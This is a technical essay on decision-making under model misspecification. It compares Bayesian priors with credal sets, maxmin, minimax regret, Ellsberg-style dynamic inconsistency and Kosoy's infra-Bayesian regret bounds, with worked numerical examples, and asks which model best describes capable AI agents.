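A credal set is much easier to get right than a single prior, because it can leave open whatever the agent can't compute. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a bet against Omega, a powerful predictor. Each round has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is independently yes with probability one-half. Omega knows the answers, can predict how its opponent would bet on either question, and asks one of them. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet gains 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

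Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that the answer to whatever question he hears is equally likely to be yes or no. He expects to gain 0.05 per round, so he bets. Say he plans to answer yes to both questions. He is right about both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he has wrong. His real expected payoff per round is

1/4 · 1.1 − 3/4 · 1 = −0.475

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. Strictly speaking, Bob can win any single round, but he is almost certain to lose over many rounds.

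Ingrid uses maxmin expected utility. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the two answers are fair and independent, while Omega's choice of question may depend on them in any way. Every plan that involves betting has a negative expected payoff under some distribution in the set. Declining always gives zero, so she declines. Ingrid can't simulate Omega, but her set still contains the true environment, so she avoids premise 1, at least for this bet.

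The result depends on Omega being able to predict the bet itself. If Ingrid could choose her answer by a coin toss that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. Her worst-case expected gain would be 0.05, so she would bet. Bob could protect himself the same way.

Bob can also escape by modeling Omega's selection. He could add the hypothesis "whatever I bet, I will be wrong three times out of four", which takes almost no computation. Suppose he gives it a prior probability of 1% and his original view the other 99%. He should stop betting once the new hypothesis's posterior probability passes about 9.5%. That typically takes about 18 rounds and costs him about 8.5 in total.

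According to Gelb, this escape requires an odd causal structure. Once Bob has heard the question, he has to believe that whichever answer he bet on would probably be wrong, as if his bet influenced the correct answer. This is less odd if he thinks of himself as choosing a complete plan before Omega picks the question, since Omega's pick does depend on his plan. A more practical drawback is that Bob needs a separate hypothesis for each way a predictor might select questions, while Ingrid's set covers them all. But if the questioner is picking at random, Ingrid gives up 0.05 per round forever and Bob usually collects it. So the bet is a serious problem for Bayesians whose hypotheses ignore their opponents' reactions, but not for every Bayesian.

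### Doubting every model

A maxmin agent is unsure which distribution in its set is right, but it acts as if one of them is. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) studied people and policymakers who recognize that their models are only approximations. Their approach starts from a single reference model q. The agent imagines an opponent who can replace q with any other distribution p, but who pays a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

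V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · KL(p‖q) }

A small λ puts only a small penalty on the opponent's changes, which represents an agent with serious doubts about its model. As λ grows, V(f) approaches ordinary expected utility under q.

Suppose the reference model gives a coin a 60% chance of heads, λ is 1, and someone offers the agent an even-money bet on heads. With a stake of 1, the imaginary opponent lowers the chance of heads to 17%. The bet is then worth −0.27, and the agent declines. With a stake of 0.1, the opponent lowers the chance only to 55%, the bet is worth 0.015, and the agent accepts. It accepts any stake below about 0.41. An agent using expected utility or maxmin, with utility equal to money, would make the same choice at every stake.

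An agent needs this sensitivity to stakes to doubt all its models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove, within their framework, that an agent who satisfies certainty independence, Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, must be a maxmin agent who fully trusts its set of models.

The formula also yields a guarantee that holds when the model is wrong. Because V(f) is a minimum over every p, including the true distribution P, the agent's real expected utility satisfies

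E_P[u(f)] ≥ V(f) − λ · KL(P‖q)

This bound weakens gradually as the reference model gets further from the truth, much like the regret bound that Kosoy would like for reinforcement learning. However, it concerns only the option the agent chose, so the agent could meet it while passing up a much better one.

The prior has hardly gone away here, since q is one. Working out the minimum gives

V(f) = −λ · ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)]

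This ranks options exactly as a Bayesian with belief q and utility function −exp(−u/λ) would. In a single decision, the agent's doubt about its model is therefore indistinguishable from extra risk aversion. The agent also ignores any event to which its model q assigns zero probability, because the KL divergence is infinite for any p that assigns that event positive probability.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine the two kinds of doubt. Their example is a policymaker with several climate models, any of which might be the best, and all of which are simplifications. They call these the structured models and write Q for the set of them. All other distributions are unstructured, and serve only to represent ways in which the structured models might be wrong. The criterion is

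V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

where c(p, q) is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. It could be λ · KL(p‖q), for example. With only one structured model, this choice gives Hansen and Sargent's criterion. If c is infinite whenever p differs from q, the result is maxmin over Q.

Suppose the agent has two models of the coin, with a 55% and a 60% chance of heads, and can stake 0.3 on heads at even money. The bet has a positive expected value under both models, so a maxmin agent accepts. Hansen and Sargent's agent also accepts if its reference model is the 60% coin and λ is 1. But with the same λ, an agent that considers both models and suspects that either could be wrong declines the bet, because it is worth −0.015 when the imaginary opponent starts from the 55% coin.

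The minimum over Q comes from an axiom called caution. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give the agent two rankings. The first puts one option above another only if every structured model agrees after an adjustment for its own possible errors, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second governs what the agent actually does. Under caution, the agent takes a sure payoff over an uncertain option unless the first ranking favors the uncertain one. Without this axiom, the agent can combine the models' evaluations in other ways, including averaging them with a prior μ:

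V(f) = Σ μ(q) · min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · KL(p‖q) }

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret μ(q) as the probability that q fits the truth best, so using a prior still makes sense under misspecification. It can't be the probability that q is true, because the agent suspects that no model in Q is true. But knowing which model fits best isn't always enough to act well. The learner who kept calling tails on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time had correctly identified the best-fitting model in its set.

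### Letting the doubt depend on the evidence

In these criteria the agent's level of doubt is fixed. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes it respond to experience. His agent uses the averaged criterion and updates μ by Bayes' rule. After each round it also compares the likelihood of the data under its best structured model with the highest likelihood in a much broader set of distributions. Its concern after t rounds is

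concern = (log-likelihood ratio) / (c · t)

where c is a positive constant, and the penalty weight λ is 1 divided by this concern. If the models predict well, the ratio per round goes to zero and the agent ends up maximizing expected utility.

In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. Its two models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.9. As with the 70% coin, an ordinary Bayesian settles on the lower figure. It then bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average, while staying out would lose nothing. For Lanzani's agent, the log-likelihood ratio per round approaches KL(0.6‖0.4), which is about 0.081. The agent stops betting on tails if its concern exceeds about 0.405, which happens when c is below 0.2.

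If the true chance of heads is 0.4, the same agent's concern declines and it earns 0.2 per round by betting on tails. A maxmin agent with these two models would never bet on either side, because it would judge each bet by whichever model is worse for that bet.

Lanzani proves that a suitable c gives the agent both advantages in a wide class of problems. The agent does nearly as well in the long run as its best safe option whatever the truth, and nearly as well as possible if one of its models is close enough to the truth. An agent whose concern is of a smaller or larger order than the average log-likelihood ratio must lose one of these advantages in some problems. If a misspecified agent is too lenient, it can settle only into a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as an ordinary Bayesian might. If it is too demanding, it can settle only into extreme worst-case reasoning.

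No single c works for every problem, though, and the theorem requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does. That excludes many problems in which the agent has to experiment. The agent also never finds the best action in the coin example. Always betting on heads would have earned 0.2 per round, so the agent's regret against that strategy still grows linearly. A learner using exponential weights on the three actions would have learned to bet on heads.

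The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani applies the theory to a central bank whose models predict the results of a cautious policy well. While the bank follows that policy, its concern about misspecification falls, and it eventually tries a more aggressive one. The models predict the results of this policy badly, so the concern rises again and the bank returns to the cautious policy.

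### Minimax regret and the menu

Minimizing worst-case regret, as in the choice between two doors with different prizes, can also serve as a general rule for single decisions. Leonard Savage discussed it in 1951. If u(f, s) is what option f pays in state s, the rule is:

choose f to minimize max over states s of { [max over g on the menu of u(g, s)] − u(f, s) }

The formula contains no prior, but the agent's choice between two options can depend on what else is on the menu, which doesn't happen under expected utility or maxmin. Suppose option f pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while g pays 4 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. The largest regret is 5 for f and 6 for g, so the agent picks f. If the menu also includes h, which pays nothing in state 1 and 12 in state 2, the largest regrets become 12 for f, 7 for g and 10 for h, so the agent picks g.

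| Option | Payoffs in states 1 and 2 | Largest regret without h | Largest regret with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10, 0 | 5 | 12 |
| g | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| h | 0, 12 | not available | 10 |

The agent switches from f to g because of an option that it doesn't take. Randomizing would remove this reversal, but an option the agent never takes could still affect its choice. For example, if h yields 6 in state 2 instead of 12, an agent that can randomize never chooses h, but adding h still lowers the best probability of choosing f from 6/11 to 5/11.

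The economists Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye have each given axioms for minimax regret, including versions that use a set of priors. In Stoye's account, the rule keeps the independence axiom that maxmin weakens, but drops the requirement that adding an option the agent doesn't choose should leave its choice unchanged. People disagree about whether dropping this requirement is irrational. The added option does change how much the agent stands to miss out on, and an agent that cares about that has a reason to respond. But another party could then steer the agent by adding options it will never take, and an analyst has to know every option available to the agent to predict what it will do.

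### Learning from data of unknown quality

An agent with a rule for single choices still needs a rule for learning. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) applies minimax regret to learning. A learner sees n signals and wants to know which of two equally likely states holds. Each signal points to the right state with the same probability, which the learner knows only to be between 1/2 and 1. An imaginary oracle knows the probability and applies Bayes' rule. The learner's regret is the expected squared difference between its belief and the oracle's, and the learner chooses a rule for forming beliefs that minimizes the largest possible regret.

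Maxmin would be useless here because the worst case is that the signals are pure noise, so the learner would ignore them. Minimax regret also penalizes the learner for ignoring signals that turn out to be good. With a single signal, the best rule is to assign probability 3/4 to the state it indicates. This is halfway between 1, the oracle's belief if signals were always right, and 1/2, its belief if they were worthless.

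When the number of signals n is large, the worst case is a mixture. The signals are worthless with probability about 0.52, and otherwise each is right with probability roughly 1/2 + 0.8/√n. For 10,000 signals this is 50.8%, which is just informative enough to keep the learner in doubt. Regret against this mixture stays above zero however many signals there are. The learner's best rule is the Bayesian posterior for the mixture, so the learner is again using a prior, but one that depends on how many signals it plans to look at.

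If the signals in fact have some fixed quality better than chance, the robust learner finds the truth, but more slowly than the oracle. Its error shrinks like e^(−C√n), where C is larger for better signals, while the oracle's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn) for some constant D. When n is large, cutting the error from one in a million to one in a trillion takes the oracle at most about twice as much data and the robust learner about four times as much. The robust learner responds too weakly to large samples, but it can respond too strongly to small ones. If signals are right 60% of the time, for example, a belief of 3/4 after one signal is too confident.

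For a learner with plenty of data from a stable source, this disadvantage seems modest because both errors soon become negligible. It matters more if data are scarce or the learner needs extreme confidence. Che and colleagues also assume that every signal comes from the same process and that the learner takes no actions while learning, so their result doesn't cover the reinforcement learning problems that make agnostic guarantees so difficult.

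### Pessimism and changes of plan

Critics of worst-case rules most often complain that they are too pessimistic. An agent that allows for every distribution evaluates each option by its worst possible outcome, and may never do anything worthwhile. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if an analyst allows too many kinds of error, "little can be said of value". In the working-paper version of their article, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) show that if the penalty function stays the same, adding structured models can lower but never raise the value the agent assigns to its decision problem. They also note that an optimal choice may be inadmissible. Suppose one option pays 1 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, while another always pays nothing. If the agent's set includes a distribution under which rain is certain, a maxmin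 agent is indifferent between them.

There are reasonable replies. The second problem arises only when options tie for best, because a unique optimal choice is always admissible. A gradual penalty like Hansen and Sargent's gives remote possibilities less influence, and Lanzani's agent becomes bolder as its models explain the data better. But someone still has to choose the set, λ or c, and that choice determines how cautious the agent is. It is a judgment about the world and its risks, much as a prior is.

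Dynamic inconsistency is a harder problem. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and then abandons it for reasons it could have foreseen. Daniel Ellsberg's urn from 1961 provides an example. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and guesses whether the ball is red or black, winning 1 if the guess is right.

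Before the draw, planning to guess black gives a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions, since 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. Planning to guess red guarantees only 1/3. A maxmin agent therefore plans to guess black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Guessing red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red. A Bayesian with a single prior would never reverse its plan this way.

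One solution is for the agent to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do this in their investment example to avoid the issue. Che and colleagues do it because their learner's largest possible regret would no longer fall as data accumulated if it worked out a new worst case for each set of data it saw. However, an agent in a complicated world can't plan in advance for every situation.

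The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered another solution in 2003. They showed that a maxmin agent is consistent if its set allows any possible belief about the first piece of news to be combined with any possible belief about what follows. To meet this condition with Ellsberg's urn, the agent has to add distributions in which yellow and black are both impossible, although it knows that 60 of the balls are one or the other. Guessing black then has a worst-case chance of winning of zero, so the agent plans to guess red and does so. This makes it consistent, but the best chance of winning it can guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

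## Learning with partial hypotheses

Ingrid was safe from Omega because her credal set contained the true environment from the start. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn which of many such sets it can rely on. Kosoy treats each set as a partial hypothesis, which constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. A partial hypothesis can be true of a world too complex for the agent to simulate. The resulting theory has regret bounds and can also have a prior, so both sides of the argument from misspecification can cite it with some justification.

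### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's first posts on the subject describe an agent that has an ordinary prior over partial hypotheses and chooses by Savage's minimax regret rule. She preferred this rule to maxmin because a maxmin agent that knows nothing about a row of slot machines has no reason to favor the one that has paid best so far.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) deals with prediction alone. Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair repeats the first. The first bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce. A complete hypothesis must give probabilities for all the bits, but a partial one can describe only the repetition. Formally, it is the set of all distributions over sequences in which second bits match first bits. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of partial hypotheses, there is a forecaster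 whose predictions converge to every hypothesis on the list that is true. She calls this setting "partially realizable".

This result bears on Taylor's objection that agnostic methods can't support plans that take years. Once Kosoy's forecaster has learned that the bits match, it also predicts that they will match any fixed number of steps ahead. Similarly, a hypothesis about gravity can support a plan for a ten-year space flight without predicting the weather on Earth.

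An ordinary Bayesian can sometimes do this too. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff's universal prior. If every second bit of a sequence is 0, a predictor with this prior learns to expect those zeros even when the other bits are uncomputable. In 2023 it was still unknown whether the predictor would also learn the right probability if the zeros were replaced by random bits with a fixed bias.

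Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to extend the approach from prediction to action. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy credits its central idea to decision theorists and economists who work on imprecise probability. But she and Appel needed a way to update credal sets that would not make an agent abandon its plans, as the maxmin agent did with Ellsberg's urn. They solved this by having the agent track the expected utility its plan would have earned in the cases that didn't occur.

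In the urn example, let b be the probability of a black ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red is 1/3 and that of yellow is 2/3 − b. The agent planned to guess black if the ball wasn't yellow. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it still counts the 2/3 − b that it expected to win from a yellow ball:

guess black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

guess red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3

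The agent therefore sticks with black and keeps its guarantee of 2/3, which Epstein and Schneider's solution would have cut to 1/3. The drawback is that its choice depends on what it would have won in a case that it knows didn't happen.

Infra-Bayesianism can also handle some predictors that the agent can't simulate. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. A simple maxmin agent that allows for either prediction takes both boxes, because the closed box might be empty. Diffractor and Vanessa add a fictional rule that an agent who proves the predictor wrong gets an infinite reward. The worst case is then always a correct prediction, so taking only the closed box is worth $1 million, taking both is worth $1,000, and the agent takes only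 the closed box. If the predictor is infallible, the agent never finds out that the rule is fictional. The general version of this method takes more care, and with an infinite reward it works only for agents that don't randomize.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied partial hypotheses to repeated choices and defined a form of regret for them. She and Appel generalized this in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). A hypothesis in this theory is a robust model M, which assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. In each round the agent picks an action a, and nature picks any distribution in M(a). Nature's pick may depend on everything that has happened so far. If r(a, o) is the reward for action a and outcome o, the guaranteed value of an action and the maximin value of the model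 are

f(a) = min over p in M(a) of E_p[r(a, o)]

V = max over actions a of f(a)

Regret against M after T rounds is the shortfall from the maximin value:

regret = T · V − E[Σ r(aₜ, oₜ)]

The expectation is taken in the environment that is worst for the agent among those consistent with M. A model is true if nature's choices always stay within the model's credal sets, so several models can be true at once. An agent with low regret against every true model earns at least roughly what the most favorable one guarantees.

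Suppose an agent has two actions. Under its only hypothesis, A has an expected reward of at least 0.6 in every round, and B's reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The guaranteed values are 0.6 for A and 0 for B, so the maximin value is 0.6. Suppose A in fact always gives a reward of 0.6 and B always gives 0.9. An agent that takes A for 10,000 rounds gets a total reward of 6,000. Its regret against the hypothesis is zero, but its regret against the best action in hindsight is 3,000.

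Maximin regret is therefore a weaker standard than regret in hindsight. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that B yields at least 0.9, which is true, low regret requires it to find B. It can do so by taking the action with the higher average reward so far and trying the other less and less often. *Performance guarantees* uses this method to prove that such problems are always learnable. Nature can't exploit this method by making B yield high rewards at first and then nothing, because the agent goes back to A when B's average drops below A's. By then, its rounds with B have still averaged about 0.6.

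With only two actions, there is little reason to use the weaker standard. EXP3 competes with the best action in hindsight, which earns at least the maximin value, so it meets both standards. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this works for any finite list of actions. But EXP3's regret bound grows with the length of the list, so the weaker standard becomes useful when the list is very large or infinite.

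Suppose an action is any number between 0 and 1, and each one always pays the same unknown reward. The best action might be 0.3717, and no amount of trial and error guarantees that the agent will find it. Now suppose that under each hypothesis, the rewards lie on or above some straight line. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the agent can try 0 and 1 and then stay with whichever pays more. No true line can rise above the better of those two rewards. After two trials, the agent earns at least the maximin value of every true hypothesis in every round, although it may never come near the best action. Learning is easy here because the hypotheses recommend only two actions, and the agent doesn't have to compete with the rest. (Kosoy has used a version of this example with curves in place of lines.)

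An action can also be a plan for a whole episode, which lets a hypothesis describe how an opponent reacts. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat in episodes of ten rounds. Its hypothesis is that the opponent copies the agent's previous move within an episode but may open with either move. The worst case is that the opponent opens by defecting, so cooperating nine times and then defecting guarantees 0 + 8 · 3 + 5 = 29, while defecting throughout guarantees only 10. Low regret against this hypothesis therefore requires an average of at least 2.9 per round, whereas ordinary regret pushes the learner toward 1. If the opponent instead defects forever after the agent defects once, the worst case is that it is already doing so, and the guaranteed value falls to 1 per round.

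### Estimating and deciding

Appel and Kosoy generalized the decision-estimation coefficient to find out which classes of robust models an agent can learn. Foster, Kakade and colleagues had introduced the coefficient for complete hypotheses. It assumes that the learner has a current estimate of the environment and chooses its actions as well as possible. It then measures how much reward per round the learner could still miss under a hypothesis that those actions would barely distinguish from the estimate.

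The combination lock with a billion combinations has a bad coefficient. Suppose the learner estimates that no combination gives a reward. However it spreads its choices, it tries some combination with probability at most one in a billion. A hypothesis under which that combination gives a reward of 1 is almost indistinguishable from the estimate, but if it is true, the learner misses nearly the whole reward.

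Appel and Kosoy had to change how the coefficient measures distance. In their version, the distance is zero whenever the hypothesis permits what the learner expects, as when the learner estimates an action's reward at 0.9 and the hypothesis allows anything from 0.7 up. They also give partial weight to hypotheses somewhat too far from the estimate, which the original version ignored. They then proved that if the coefficient shrinks like some power of the permitted distance, and the learner has a good enough way of making estimates, its regret can grow more slowly than some power of T below one. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve this. The bounds leave a considerable gap. For some problems, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

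The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. This idea goes back to *Logical Induction*, and Kosoy also used it in 2017. Each model has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true and the odds keep contradicting it, its bettor profits steadily. Since no bettor can have more than the total wealth, the odds can't contradict a true model for long. The error in one round is at most 1. With a million models, the total error relative to any true model stays below about 19 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. Bayesian updating has a similar bound for complete hypotheses.

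The estimated rewards can be wrong even when the error by this measure is low. Suppose an action always yields a reward of 0.8, and a true model guarantees at least 0.7, but the odds keep implying 0.9. The odds are consistent with the model, yet they overestimate the reward every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the odds overestimate rewards and starts with about half the wealth in the market.

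They apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine a set of distributions over the next state and reward. Their example is a household robot that can describe objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but people only with sets. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they prove a regret bound of

Õ(H · √(S³ · A · T))

The best earlier bound was

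Õ(H² · (S · A · T²)^(1/3))

The symbol Õ means that the bounds leave out constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy assume smaller total rewards per episode, which accounts for one factor of H. With that factor removed from the earlier bound, the new one is lower only when T exceeds about S⁷ · A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. After a trillion episodes of 10 steps, the new bound on average regret is about 0.0006 per episode, compared with about 0.0034 for the earlier one. The new result mainly improves how regret grows over very long periods.

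The proof replaces each robust model with a cruder one. In each state, the cruder model uses a single inequality to constrain the effects of one recommended action, and it doesn't constrain any other action. It is true whenever the original is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original. So the agent can do well by learning only the guarantees that a good policy needs. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could have regret that grows like √T.

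### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Premise 1 is about what an agent can compute, so an exponential-time algorithm is of limited use in answering it. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner for a class of these problems with infinitely many actions. Each action is a point in a ball of any dimension, each outcome is a point in another ball, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. For example, if an agent sets several dials and reads several gauges, a hypothesis might be that the first gauge's average reading is twice the first dial's setting. This hypothesis could leave the other gauges unconstrained.

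The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible and starts with a very small set of them.

1. It picks the action with the best worst case among the outcomes in its guess. Because the guess leaves out real possibilities, this worst case tends to look too good, so the learner is optimistic about actions it hasn't tested.
2. It repeats the action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes.
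3. If the average fits the guess, the reward was about as good as the learner expected, and regret in that block is low. If not, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume of the guess by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log T of them.

The learner may never discover all the equations. If nature uses only some of the outcomes available to it, the learner doesn't need to know about the others.

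With blocks of fixed length, regret grows like T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, improved this to √T with an algorithm that ends a block as soon as the average is too far from the guess. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because an ordinary linear bandit problem is a special case.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would lead to efficient solutions for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, if the actions form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations may contain products of action and outcome coordinates. In all these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that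 knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard. So an agent with partial hypotheses can avoid simulating the world, but it may still be unable to work out what its hypotheses imply. Demski and Garrabrant raised a similar problem about an agent that knows the laws of physics.

### Which hypotheses have to be true

All these guarantees still require at least one true hypothesis in the class. Suppose an agent considers only the hypotheses that A yields at least 0.6 and that B yields at least 0.8, when in fact A yields 0.3 and B yields 0.5. Both hypotheses are false, so the regret bounds no longer apply.

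We can always add a vacuous hypothesis that allows every distribution. It is always true, but its maximin value is the lowest possible reward, so any behavior has zero regret against it. More usefully, we can add a series of weaker hypotheses, such as that A yields at least 0.5, at least 0.4 and so on. The guarantee is then as good as the strongest one that is true. Ordinary Bayesians have no equivalent, because changing the numbers in a false complete hypothesis usually produces another false one. This is the main way partial hypotheses address premise 2, since the guarantee weakens but doesn't disappear as the true hypotheses get less informative.

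Someone still has to choose hypotheses that suit the environment. If an action gives a reward of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, its guaranteed reward for a single day is 0. An agent needs a hypothesis about pairs of days to be sure of averaging 0.5, while EXP3 would average about 0.5 without any hypothesis.

A true hypothesis that is too weak can also permit absurd behavior. *Performance guarantees* illustrates this with an agent that knows a hot stove burns its hand but has no good hypothesis about the rest of its life. Suppose each sunny day is worth 3, and each day without touching the stove is worth 1. The agent's only hypothesis is correct about the stove but leaves the weather open, so its maximin value is 1 per day, because it might never be sunny. If the agent touches the stove on any day when at least half of all earlier days were sunny, its total never falls more than 1 below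 what the hypothesis guarantees, whatever the weather. The agent therefore has low regret. Yet in a place where 60% of days are sunny, it burns its hand almost every day and averages 1.8 instead of 2.8.

If the agent also has the hypothesis that each day has at least a 50% chance of sun, with the same facts about the stove, it has to average 2.5 in that place, which rules this policy out. But *Performance guarantees* points out that good and bad spells of ever-increasing length would make any hypothesis about a fixed period false. It calls the general guarantees "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. Low regret permits policies like this one but doesn't require them, and an algorithm designed for some other purpose would be unlikely to follow one. The example is the counterpart of the learner that pressed the bad button as long as a coin alternated, whose hypothesis class excluded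 the truth, whereas this agent's only hypothesis is true.

### Whether this is still Bayesian

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over its partial hypotheses. If w(M) is the weight of hypothesis M, the value of a policy is

Σ w(M) · [min over environments consistent with M of expected total reward]

Suppose an agent must choose once between A and B. It gives weight 0.5 to the hypothesis that A's reward is at least 0.6 and B's could be anything, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that B's reward is at least 0.8 and A's could be anything. The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses as a Bayesian would. It therefore values A at 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.3 and B at 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, and chooses B.

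This can reasonably be seen as a repaired form of Bayesianism. A complete hypothesis is a credal set with one member, so the ordinary Bayesian is a special case. Diffractor and Vanessa give counterparts of Bayes' rule and of Wald's complete-class theorem. An agent that maximizes the value above learns any learnable countable class of partial hypotheses, provided that every hypothesis has positive weight. The same is true of ordinary Bayesians and complete hypotheses. The guarantees also rest on a form of the grain-of-truth assumption, though a much weaker one.

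The prior is easy to remove, however. Appel and Kosoy's bounds and those of Kosoy and Pathak hold for each hypothesis separately, against an adversary, without reference to how probable the hypothesis is. In Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, the prior is only the bettors' starting wealth. The weights also can't be probabilities that the hypotheses are true, because two partial hypotheses can both be true, while the weights of all the hypotheses must sum to one. They work more like the weights in the mixture bound, which limit how much the learner can lose relative to each hypothesis. For example, if the weighted average of an agent's regrets is 5, its regret against a hypothesis with weight 0.01 is at most 500. On this view, infra-Bayesianism is a regret theory whose comparators are the guaranteed values of true hypotheses.

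Pathak has proposed another way to combine the two traditions. The agent would keep complete hypotheses and ordinary regret, but use a credal set to express its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. It would minimize its expected regret under the worst distribution in the set. This is worst-case regret if the set contains every distribution over the hypotheses, and Bayesian regret if it contains only one. Kosoy objected that the proposal doesn't deal with misspecification, since every hypothesis is still a complete description of an environment and all of them may be false. Even if an agent is less certain about its prior, it still needs hypotheses that leave parts of the environment unspecified.

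For a learnable class, it makes little difference in the long run whether we call the theory Bayesian, because an agent can meet the same bounds with or without a prior. The distinction matters when there are traps. Partial hypotheses don't make low regret possible in the problem with two doors, but an infra-Bayesian agent with a prior still chooses the door with the higher weighted value, and that choice depends on its prior as much as the ordinary Bayesian's did.

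## Which model describes capable AI systems

According to premise 4, the better model of a capable agent is the one whose guarantees hold in the environments the agent actually meets. But an agent can do well in an environment where no theorem guarantees that it will. A commuter who takes the train every day and never considers the bus does fine in a city with good trains, but would have high regret in a city without them. Premise 4 holds only if capable agents don't succeed in this way, through a fixed habit that happens to suit their environment.

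### Selection and the need for a good prior

Kosoy and Jessica Taylor argued about this in 2018, in the comments under Kosoy's first description of her agenda. Kosoy suspected that intelligence involves being effective in all or most environments, not only on average over a broad collection of them. This would help explain why intelligent agents outcompete agents that rely on instinct, and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a fairly narrow range of environments.

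Taylor didn't see why either fact required it. Suppose there is a simple Bayesian design, something like AIXI but able to treat itself as part of the world, and some simple prior makes it work well in our world. Evolution tries many priors and could find this one. The resulting animal would be very capable here but might not do well in most other worlds.

This is more plausible the simpler the prior is. If specifying the prior takes 20 bits, there are only about a million candidates, and selection could try them all. If it takes 500 bits, there are more than 10^150, and selection would need some way to improve a prior step by step.

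Kosoy felt that a theory of intelligence should not make success in this particular world look like a coincidence. Taylor answered that selection already removes the coincidence. The disagreement later narrowed. Selection explains why an evolved agent has a good prior if a good simple prior exists, but Kosoy argued that the existence of such a prior also needs explaining, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain it. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing the laws of physics, if they are simple enough, and work out the rest. There is no similar argument for a bounded agent, whose prior must require little computation and still predict a world far more complex than the agent.

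I don't think this gets Kosoy all the way to premise 4, because the explanation might lie in the world.

Kosoy herself has pointed to one such feature, the separation of scales. People learned a great deal about everyday objects without knowing any string theory, and we might never have understood physics if that had been impossible. In a world like that, a small prior can be enough to learn a lot, and an agent fitted to that world could still fail in worlds without the same structure. But an agent that exploits such a general regularity will do well in every environment that shares it, and there may be many of these.

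Kosoy also cites the breadth of human ability, which she thinks would be very unlikely if intelligence were a bundle of unrelated methods, each fitted to one problem by trial and error. Another commenter proposed an intermediate view, in which intelligence is a large collection of methods that each help a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. The human body similarly can do many kinds of physical jobs without having a simple core. Kosoy found this view plausible, though she suspected that only a few of the methods matter much. If the commenter is right, neither a single prior nor a single regret bound may describe the whole agent very well.

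In a later discussion of her work, Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret (regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior) that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this is true even of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. If she is right, there is little contrast left between the two models.

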